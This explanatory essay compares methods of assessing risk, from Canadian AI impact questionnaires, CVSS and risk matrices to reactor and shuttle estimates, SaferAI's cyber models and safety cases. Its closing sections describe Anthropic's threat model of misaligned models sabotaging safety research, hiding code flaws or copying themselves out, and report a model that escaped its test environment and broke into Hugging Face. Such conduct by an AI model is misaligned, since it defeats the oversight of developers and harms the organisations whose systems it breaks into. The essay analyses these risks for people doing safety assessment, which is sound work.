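PSPC's raw score was 54 and its safeguard score was 38. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set the maximums at 126 and 46 in what appears to be the same version of the questionnaire. PSPC had therefore earned 83% of the safeguard points, enough for the deduction, which lowered its score from 54 to 46. Its share of the maximum fell from 43% to 37%. Both percentages are in Level II, so the deduction did not change what PSPC had to do.

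One of PSPC's answers raised the risk score because of a benefit. PSPC rated the effect on people's health and well-being as "moderate", which added 2 points, because it expected the assistant to relieve its staff of dull work and reduce their stress. The total score doesn't show this, but a reader can find it in the published answers within a few minutes.

A few points can also change a tool's level when its score is near a boundary. Another federal assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, gave a tool for managing employment insurance work a score of 30. If it used the same version, that score was 24% of the maximum and put the tool at Level I, with no expert review. Three more points, the number PSPC received for public scrutiny, would have moved it to Level II.

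### Problems with adding up the answers

Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The resulting totals can understate severe impacts. Under the current version, a system with the worst possible answer to every question about impact would score 52. Adding the maximum for the type of decision would bring it to 60, which is 36% of the maximum of 169 and only Level II. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having "irreversible and perpetual" effects, yet a system with those effects could be allowed to make decisions alone. A real system would probably score more points for its data and algorithm, but it would need about 26 more to reach Level III. A rule that placed any system with irreversible, very high impacts in Level III or IV would fix this.

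The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has investigated its system thoroughly can therefore score higher than one that has not. Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Opus 4, applying stronger safeguards because it was in doubt. The Canadian rule may keep the questionnaire manageable for small projects, but not knowing a system's health effects is a poor reason to assign it a lower level.

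The questionnaire has the same problem with scale as the hospital. Departments state what proportion of their clients the system will cover, not how many people that is. A system covering all 2,000 clients of a small programme gets the same points on this question as one covering all two million clients of a large programme.

### Severity scores in computer security

Security teams have long used a more precise score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, and how far it would expose or alter data or disable a system. A published method turns these answers into a score, and 9 or above counts as critical. FIRST, the international association of security teams that maintains CVSS, stresses that the basic score measures severity, not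 risk. A critical flaw on a computer with no network connection may pose less risk than a moderate one on a public website.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has been extending CVSS to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In a 2025 draft of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, the analyst gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features, such as autonomy, memory and use of tools. The analyst averages the total with the flaw's CVSS score, then adjusts the result for how actively attackers are exploiting the flaw. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9, in an agent with 5 points, gets a 7 before the adjustment. The features are supposed to make a flaw more dangerous, but here they lower its score because the method gives a point of autonomy the same weight as a point of severity.

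CVSS also provides some of the better evidence on how much raters disagree. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 of its users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some scoring questions inconsistently, even for very common types of flaw. When 59 participants rated the same flaws again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave a different severity rating. CVSS defines its terms in far more detail than most risk matrices do, so a scale on which 3 means "moderate damage to public trust" is unlikely to produce more consistent ratings. Most participants still considered CVSS useful, which is reasonable if they use it to decide which of several hundred flaws to look at first.

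### Why a higher score can mean a lower risk

Better definitions would reduce disagreement but would not make the arithmetic valid. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for managers, describes a widespread belief that the ranking in a matrix reflects an underlying numerical ranking. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the two rankings can differ greatly.

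A simple risk matrix might have two levels on each side, with probability and severity both running from 0 to 1. A risk is high if both values exceed 0.5, medium if only one does, and low if neither does.

| | Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 |
| Risk B | 0.49 | 1.0 | Medium | 0.49 |

A manager who follows the ratings will deal with A first, although B is nearly twice as large. A finer grid makes such mistakes smaller but can't remove them, because some risks will always fall on either side of a boundary. It also gives raters more levels to disagree about.

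Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They do worst when more severe risks are less probable. Suppose that probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk on a list. A risk with 0.375 for both is rated low, and the product of the two values is 0.14. A risk with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, but its product is only 0.065. Every medium risk on this list has a smaller product than every low one, so the manager would do better to choose between them at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which are common in practice because organisations put the most effort into preventing the worst events.

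Rare catastrophes are also hard to place on a matrix. One of Cox's conditions for a sensible matrix is that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. But the bottom row, for the least likely events, includes probabilities very close to zero, so even its most severe cell contains some tiny risks. A matrix that meets the condition therefore cannot have a red cell in that row. The lowest level on the UK government's scale runs up to 5%. A team that colours the most severe cell at that level red will stop some projects over negligible risks, but a team that does not may approve a project with a 4% chance of disaster.

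Cox's results are mathematical, so they show that matrices can mislead but not how often they do in real organisations. Hazards in a real register may differ by factors of thousands, which would make them easier to sort than random pairs. Cox also notes that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, so their defenders have had little evidence too.

### Why arithmetic on ranking scales is unsound

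Because the steps of a ranking scale have no fixed size, severity levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 could equally well be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. But the choice of labels can decide which risk comes out on top:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Score with labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Score with labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk C | 3 | Third level | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Risk D | 2 | Fourth level | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 |

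D now ranks above C, although neither risk has changed. This can't happen when losses are measured in money. If one loss is larger than another in pounds, it is also larger in dollars, because a pound is worth the same number of dollars whatever the size of the loss.

Some designers try to solve the problem by giving the steps a fixed size, for instance by making each level ten times as likely or ten times as severe as the one below. This is an improvement, but the team should then add the levels instead of multiplying them, because each extra level multiplies the risk by ten. For example, a risk at likelihood 1 and severity 5 is ten times as large as one at likelihood 2 and severity 3. Adding the levels gives 6 and 5, but multiplying them gives 5 and 6, which ranks the smaller risk higher. In general, multiplying such levels scores risks in the middle of the grid too high relative to very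 rare and very severe ones, which developers of general-purpose models worry about most.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes that organisations should move to fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values and probability distributions. That would solve the arithmetic problem, but it requires data or expert estimates that a team may not have.

### What scores are good for

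Talbot (2018), a practitioner's defence of matrices, lists more modest benefits. Matrices help workshop participants keep to the subject and rank risks with some consistency, and they prompt a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. For example, someone who knows that 4 is green and 5 is amber can choose scores that give the colour they want.

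Scoring is also quick. A department with 80 AI tools can't commission a detailed study of each, but an hour with a questionnaire is enough to separate a tool that books meeting rooms from one that helps decide who gets disability benefits. The crudeness of the scale matters little here because the tools' risks are so far apart. Raters may disagree about whether the benefits tool should score 15 or 20, but few would put it below the booking tool.

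Auditors also benefit if they can see the individual answers. PSPC claimed that its assistant would have little to no impact on people's privacy and gave its reason, so anyone can dispute either one. A long written argument may contain the same claim, but an auditor would have to search for it.

This defence covers sorting, where the score determines how closely someone looks at a system next. It also depends on mistakes being easy to correct. If a harmless tool is placed at Level II, the department pays for an unnecessary review, but nobody may look again at a dangerous tool placed at Level I. A sorting scheme therefore needs a way for reviewers to raise a system's level and some checks on systems with low scores.

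The defence does not justify using a score to accept a particular risk. The hospital can reasonably treat the drafting tool's score of 4 as a reason to examine it less urgently than something that scores 20. But the score does not justify releasing the tool, because it would be the same with twice as many patients, or if reviewers caught 85% or 99% of errors. The hospital also cannot use the score to decide whether a pharmacist's check is worth paying for. The tool is already at the lowest likelihood level, so another safeguard that reduces likelihood could not improve its score.

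Ebersbach and Powers recommend supporting expert ratings with measured quantities. The hospital could simply write "0.06% of 50,000 summaries a year" beside the 4 in its risk register. It could also send every risk with a severity of 5 for a fuller assessment, so that a low likelihood score could not offset the possibility of a death.

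## Estimating probabilities and expected harm

A score of 4 does not show how many patients the hospital's drafting tool would harm. The hospital group already has enough test figures for a rough answer:

- The tool drafts 50,000 summaries a year. At an error rate of 0.6%, 300 drafts contain a medication error.
- Reviewers catch 90% of these errors, so 30 faulty summaries go out.
- About 5% of uncaught errors cause serious harm, so the tool seriously harms 1.5 patients a year.

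The tool's absolute risk is 50,000 × 0.006 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1.5 serious harms a year. Staff who write summaries without the tool let an error through in 0.1% of them, or 50 a year, which at the same 5% means 2.5 serious harms. The tool's marginal risk is therefore 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, or one fewer serious harm a year than the process it replaces.

The expected harm of 1.5 is an average over many years. Even if this estimate is exactly right, the hospital has about a 22% chance of a year with no serious harm and a 19% chance of a year with three or more. The hospital could therefore learn little about the estimate's accuracy from the first year's harms. It would learn sooner by counting the medication errors that pharmacists and patients' own doctors report. It expects 30 of these with the tool and 50 without, although some will go unreported.

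### Which input decides the answer

Each input could be wrong, so the hospital should change them one at a time and see how the estimate changes. In the table below, the first range is the 95% confidence interval for 12 errors in 2,000 drafts, which accounts only for sampling error. The other ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Figure used | Possible range | Serious harms a year with the tool | Serious harms a year without it |
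|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a medication error | 0.6% | 0.34% to 1.05% | 0.9 to 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 70% to 95% | 0.8 to 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Uncaught errors that cause serious harm | 5% | 2% to 10% | 0.6 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Summaries with an uncaught error when staff write them | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.2% | 1.5 | 1.3 to 5 |

The estimate depends most on the catch rate. If reviewers catch 70% of errors instead of 90%, the tool seriously harms 4.5 patients a year, nearly twice as many as staff do. The tool and staff cause equal harm at a catch rate of about 83%. If the hospital had chosen a limit of one serious harm a year, reviewers would have to catch at least 93% of errors.

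If the same share of the tool's errors and the staff's errors cause serious harm, that share does not affect the comparison between them, because it multiplies both sides. But the shares may differ. A doctor who mistypes a dose may write something absurd that any pharmacist would query, while a language model may name a plausible drug that the patient has never taken.

The staff's own error rate is easy to overlook. It is probably higher than recorded, because measuring it requires finding errors that nobody caught at the time. A higher staff error rate would make the tool look better by comparison.

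The hospital should therefore spend its next testing budget on the reviewers. Suppose clinicians caught 36 of 40 planted errors in its trial, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 96%, so the true rate could easily be below 83%. If clinicians caught 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%. A larger trial reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. To find out whether tired clinicians do worse, the hospital would have to plant errors unannounced on night shifts and make sure someone removes them before they reach a patient.

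The hospital could combine several uncertainties by running a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an error rate and a catch rate at random, choosing likelier values more often, works out the resulting harm, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the error rate has the range in the table and the catch rate probably lies between 75% and 96%, with 90% in the middle. If both follow a common type of skewed distribution (lognormal), the results centre on 1.5 serious harms a year, and 95% of them fall between about 0.5 and 4.4. About one run in six gives more than 2.5. The managers would then know that the tool will probably reduce harm but has roughly a one in six chance of increasing it, though they should also know that these results depend partly on a guess, the 75% lower figure for the catch rate.

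### How many tests a low failure rate needs

If none of the 2,000 test drafts listed another patient's medicines, the hospital still could not conclude that this never happens. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no failures gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 drafts the limit is 0.15%, or 75 such summaries a year. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

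To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. At 50,000 summaries a year, the hospital would take 60 years to produce that many. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

The formula is also valid only if the tester recognises every failure. If an automated checker misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. The trials must be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The risk from deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. Someone who finds the one prompt in a million that defeats a safeguard can reuse it and share it with others.

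A developer can try to avoid this limit by testing safeguards separately. Suppose one filter checks users' requests and another checks the model's answers, and the developer runs about 3,000 failure-free trials of each to show that it misses fewer than one dangerous case in 1,000. If the filters fail independently, both will miss the same case less than once in a million. But the same disguised wording may get past both. If one in 100 of the cases that get past the first filter also gets past the second, the combined rate could be up to 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than if the filters failed independently.

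### The 1975 reactor study

Nuclear engineers had the same problem on a much larger scale. By 1975, commercial reactors of the main American types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. By the 3/n rule, that record can only support an upper limit of about 1.5% a year on each reactor's chance of a meltdown. Regulators later set a target of less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, which would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to demonstrate.

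To estimate the probability of a reactor accident, engineers broke it into parts. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a pump that does not run, and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers estimate the probability of each part and combine the estimates. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and its first large-scale use was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

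The executive summary put the yearly chance of a person living near a nuclear plant being killed by a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning. A graph compared the risk from 100 nuclear plants with the risk from meteors. Rasmussen's team estimated that their accident probabilities might be five times too high or too low. They did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, and thought a broader part of society should decide that.

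Three years later a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis gave its verdict. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the error ranges were "greatly understated". They found several reasons:

- For many failures there was too little data.
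- Some of the statistical methods were wrong.
- Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.
- Nobody can list every possible accident, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how a common cause works. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables that served many safety systems. The operators then improvised another way to cool the reactor. Lewis and colleagues cited this as an example of human adaptability, which the study had been unable to quantify, making its estimates too pessimistic. The study therefore had errors in both directions, and nobody knew which were larger. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with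 an interviewer that the findings might be right but impossible to check.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, disagreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were at most four times too optimistic and probably quite pessimistic. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the predictions with operating experience, reports the institute's view that the error ranges were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

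The reviewers criticized the summary most harshly, which most policymakers had read instead of the full report. It did not make the uncertainty clear enough, and its graphs of fatalities included only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer. The full report was so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check the calculations. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

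Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound and recommended wider use, although one of the seven members doubted that it could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were rare enough. Where data were missing, they advised engineers to map how accidents could unfold and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" beyond rough bounds. They also complained that the NRC had ignored one of the study's most useful findings, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the overall risk.

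In March 1979, a routine disturbance, a valve that stuck open and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had correctly identified the main dangers, although its absolute probabilities were still in dispute. This supports using such estimates to rank dangers even when the totals are unreliable.

### Estimates before the Challenger accident

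NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

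The flight record was compatible with both estimates, because by the 3/n rule 24 successful flights support only an upper limit of about 12% on the failure rate. Other rockets provided better evidence. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights with solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. A safety officer thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that a vehicle carrying people had to be more reliable, but the need for a low failure rate was not evidence that the rate was low.

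NASA lost the vehicle on two of its 135 shuttle flights, or about 1 in 68. After the Challenger accident, it began applying probabilistic risk assessment to the shuttle, which required engineers to trace any risk figure for the whole vehicle back to its parts.

The numbers misled people in different ways. Readers could find the reactor study's faults by working through its calculations, as Lewis and colleagues did. The shuttle managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had no comparable calculation behind it, so there was little to check. Stating numbers was still useful, because if the managers and engineers had both called the risk "low", nobody would have known that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

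### SaferAI's method for estimating cyber risk

In December 2025, SaferAI, a Paris nonprofit that works on AI risk management, applied this approach to cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates how much more damage attackers would do each year with help from AI.

Murray and colleagues first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They kept combinations that were realistic, had happened often before and did not duplicate one another, and left out those in which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine remaining scenarios range from invoice fraud by amateurs to ransomware attacks on companies to espionage by a leading state.

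For each scenario they multiplied four factors. The example below uses made-up figures:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| **Expected damage each year** | **$20 million** | **$101 million** |

If each factor grows by half, the total grows fivefold, so an expert who guesses 50% too high on every factor will overstate the total by a factor of five. Murray and colleagues also split the chance of success into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They assumed that an attack fails if any stage fails, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

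The researchers then set a baseline, which was the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI. They based it mostly on security reports and past cases, and one expert checked each model. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about their losses.

To connect an AI system's abilities to the four factors, the researchers then looked at more than 20 sets of cybersecurity tests and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles, while BountyBench uses real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could complete.

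No test result directly shows how many more companies an attacker could rob, so the researchers used expert elicitation, a structured way to turn specialists' judgement into probabilities. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts answered questions such as how likely attackers would be to complete a given stage of the attack if they had an AI system able to do a given task. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons at an online workshop and then estimated again.

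The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 such estimates from each expert in each round. It took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert looked through its estimates for implausible values.

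Finally, the researchers put everything into a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which quantities depend on which others and with what probabilities. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation on it, as in the hospital example, but each run took all its values from one expert, so the spread of results preserves the experts' disagreements. If one of three experts expects a great deal of damage and the other two expect little, about a third of the runs will show a great deal of damage. A simple average would hide this disagreement.

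### What the cyber models found

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when the researchers assumed an AI system that could complete every task in both sets. In some scenarios AI increased the damage mostly by adding attackers, and in others by making attacks more likely to succeed or more costly for the victim. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

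The researchers had already excluded scenarios in which they expected AI to matter little, so seven out of nine is not strong evidence that AI makes most cyberattacks worse. The largest increase with 2025 AI was in the amateur fraud scenario, which depends on deceiving people. Neither set of tests measures that skill, so this result rests mainly on the language model's reasoning about how AI helps to write personalised emails.

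Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the language model's estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of the method. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by giving less weight to rare disasters. For example, if an attack usually costs its victim $1 million but costs $50 million one time in 20, the average is $3.45 million. Leaving out the rare disaster lowers the average to about $1 million, although attackers have become no less dangerous.

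Murray and colleagues could compare human experts with the language model only on the one scenario that both had estimated. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. The model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These gaps multiply, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The model supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, so those results may well be too low.

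The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges to allow for this, but others hardly widened theirs. Agreeing with the group would not prove an expert right, since all nine could be wrong.

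Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models useful for comparisons, such as comparing the stages of an attack to see where defenders should concentrate. A developer would have further reasons for caution, because the models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. The models also cover only some kinds of attack, so the nine results do not add up to the total damage a release would cause.

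### A comparison of two approaches

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of a workshop with 22 experts. It compares SaferAI's approach with one that Jackson and others had proposed earlier that year. Murray is also an author, so the comparison comes largely from the people who developed the two methods.

SaferAI follows particular attacks from start to finish and estimates the damage. Jackson uses a Bayesian network that includes defences as well as attackers' abilities to estimate whether the risk has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI's method is therefore better for working out which safeguard would help most, while Jackson's is better for deciding whether a developer should stop.

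Jackson's networks have two technical drawbacks. A standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot easily represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. It also becomes unmanageable as it grows. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no factors, someone has to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

SaferAI's models need fewer numbers because they mostly treat the factors as independent once the AI system's test results are known. Jackson and colleagues doubt this is realistic, since an AI system good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Modelling these links would take many more estimates, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and hardly any data exist for most pairs.

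The workshop's participants favoured using several models instead of looking for the best one. If two models give different totals for the damage but both rank the same safeguard first, a developer can have some confidence in the ranking. If the rankings differ too, the developer at least knows which assumptions to examine. Participants also suggested checking parts of a model with experiments, for example by measuring how much better novices do at a hacking task with AI help. Such a trial can test the estimate for one step in the model, but it can't show that the model includes every step.

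Opinions were divided on using language models as estimators. Experts who understand both AI and cybersecurity are scarce and expensive, so a cheap substitute would be very useful. But a developer would then rely on one AI system to judge the danger of another that may have been built similarly. A more capable system might even recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Developers could reasonably use language models for first drafts of the estimates and save the human experts for the few that change the result.

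### Whether the numbers are worth having

Numbers help people find out what they disagree about. Two doctors might both accept that clinical review is "effective", although one assumes a catch rate of 90% and the other 70%. Once they write these figures down, they can see that one expects 1.5 serious harms a year and the other 4.5, and that a trial on the night shift could settle their disagreement.

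A developer also needs numbers to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. Suppose free access to a model would add $200 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks, and the acceptance criterion allows $10 million. A safeguard that prevents 90% of the extra damage leaves $20 million, so the developer needs one that prevents at least 95%. Without these figures, the developer could say only that the safeguard "substantially reduced" the risk, which would be true at either 90% or 95%.

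Events can also contradict a numerical prediction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If recorded losses hardly change, the model needs review. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is weaker for catastrophes, since the estimate is meant to prevent the event that would test it.

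Critics reply that such figures look more reliable than they are. Ranges help, but Lewis and colleagues found that the ranges in the reactor study were far too narrow. Participants in the 2026 workshop also warned that a complicated model with little data can give a false sense of accuracy, because its results depend heavily on poorly founded guesses. An organisation can reduce the problem by rounding heavily and publishing the most important assumption beside the result. For example, the hospital might report "one or two serious harms a year, if reviewers catch 90% of errors", so that managers would be less likely to repeat the number without the condition.

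Risk estimates omit unrecognised dangers, so Jackson and colleagues accept that many current estimates may be lower bounds. Written assessments omit the same dangers, but a numerical total looks complete in a way that a list of arguments does not. A lower bound that exceeds the acceptance criterion is enough to reject a release, but one that falls below it cannot justify approval, because the missing scenarios might push the total over the limit.

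Some critics also doubt that breaking the problem into small questions helps at all. An expert who is asked directly for next year's total damage can allow for defenders spending more after heavy losses, or for many criminals taking up a newly profitable attack. A chain of narrow estimates can easily miss both. But experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and when asked a broad question, each may imagine a different attack. It is sensible to ask for the total as well as the parts. If the parts multiply to $100 million but the same experts expect a total of $1 billion, the model is missing something.

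Adaptive attackers are the hardest problem because, unlike a faulty reactor valve, they can look for whatever the defenders have neglected. A developer that blocks the most profitable attack may push criminals towards one that it never modelled. Jackson and colleagues recommend updating a risk model when the evidence changes, for example after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. That keeps the estimate from going badly out of date, but attackers may still change tactics before anyone has revised it. This is much less of a problem for the hospital, where most errors come from a drafting tool and tired clinicians rather than from deliberate attempts to get past the reviewers.

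## Writing a documented assessment

The hospital's estimate of 1.5 serious harms a year assumes that reviewers will catch as many errors on the wards as they did in the trial. Multiplying the figures does not support that assumption. A documented assessment has to include a defense of it and the reasons to doubt it.

### The parts of a written assessment

For the drafting tool, a short assessment might contain the following:

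| Part | What the hospital could write |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The tool puts a wrong medicine or dose in a summary, the reviewer misses it, and the patient's own doctor prescribes from it |
| Claim | Reviewers on the wards will catch at least 83% of errors |
| Evidence | Clinicians caught 36 of 40 planted errors in a trial |
| Counter-evidence | During the trial, some doctors signed drafts within ten seconds |
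| Limitations | No test patient had moved between wards |
| Overall judgement | The tool will probably do less harm than staff do now, but only if reviewers read the drafts, so it should start on two wards |

The threat model describes who or what could cause harm, and by what route. The rest of the assessment covers only what the threat model includes. This threat model leaves out doctors who ask the tool for dosing advice, so the judgement does not apply to them.

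A claim should be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The tool is safe" is too vague to test, but the hospital can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, and could find next month that it is only 75%. Debate should focus on whether reviewers catch more than 83% of errors, because at that rate the tool and the staff cause equal harm.

Counter-evidence is a reason to think a claim is false, whereas a limitation is something nobody has examined. The ten-second signatures are counter-evidence because they suggest that the catch rate may fall once the trial is over. The lack of data on patients who changed wards is a limitation because nobody can say whether the tool handles them well or badly. Authors who want a project to go ahead will find it easier to admit limitations than to look for counter-evidence.

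The overall judgement should depend on everything above it. If the assessors would have reached the same conclusion without the ten-second signatures, they have not really taken those signatures into account.

### How a safety case arranges the parts

A safety case puts the claims in a hierarchy, with one main claim at the top and the claims that support it below. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since taken it up. Engineers often draw the hierarchy as a diagram. The hospital's might read:

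- **Main claim:** on the two trial wards, the tool causes no more serious medication harm than staff do now.
  - About 0.6% of drafts contain a medication error. *Evidence: 12 errors in 2,000 test drafts.*
  - Reviewers catch at least 83% of these errors. *Evidence: the trial with planted errors.*
  - An uncaught error by the tool is no more dangerous than one by a member of staff. *Evidence: none yet.*

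The gap in the last line is obvious here, but a reader could easily miss it in 40 pages of prose.

Evidence also needs an argument to connect it to the claim. The trial supports the second claim only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to give a reason for believing that. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for leaving out this step. In that safety case, the evidence appears directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough.

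*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also makes the broader criticism that AI developers write safety cases too late. They mostly write them at the end, to show that a finished model has no dangerous abilities, whereas engineers in aviation or nuclear power start the safety case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. One of the works Feakins and colleagues have in mind is *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share safety cases.

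Developers could record more of their choices, such as what they filter out of training data. But they often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, in the way an engineer can explain why a thicker engine blade withstands a bird strike. Until that changes, their assessments will have to rely more on tests of the finished model.

### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a long argument of this kind. The part on "misalignment in high-stakes settings" covers a model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. The definition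 excludes honest mistakes.

The threat model lists eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide a flaw in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers.

In February, Anthropic had arranged its argument by type of evidence, starting with experience of earlier models and the incentives that training creates. The August version follows a formula:

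**Risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated**

Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment. It already knows about some. It might have missed others that are pervasive, meaning that they affect the model across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that they appear only in circumstances too narrow for testing to catch reliably. In simplified form, the ratings are:

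| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

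Claim 7 is that the eight routes cover the threats well enough. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

Mowshowitz objects that the formula, though true as an accounting identity, multiplies things nobody can measure. Even so, it makes disagreement more precise. For example, Mowshowitz accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but rejects the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the damage from it, because people rarely fix a problem they have not noticed. If that is right, nearly all the reassurance in that row has to come from the first factor.

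Mowshowitz also rejects Claim 7. A company's success with eight dangers it listed and prepared for is poor evidence about a ninth it did not prepare for. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mowshowitz considers most of the damage incidental to the model's goal, whereas Anthropic's threat model concentrates on intended harm.

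### What depends on the first claim

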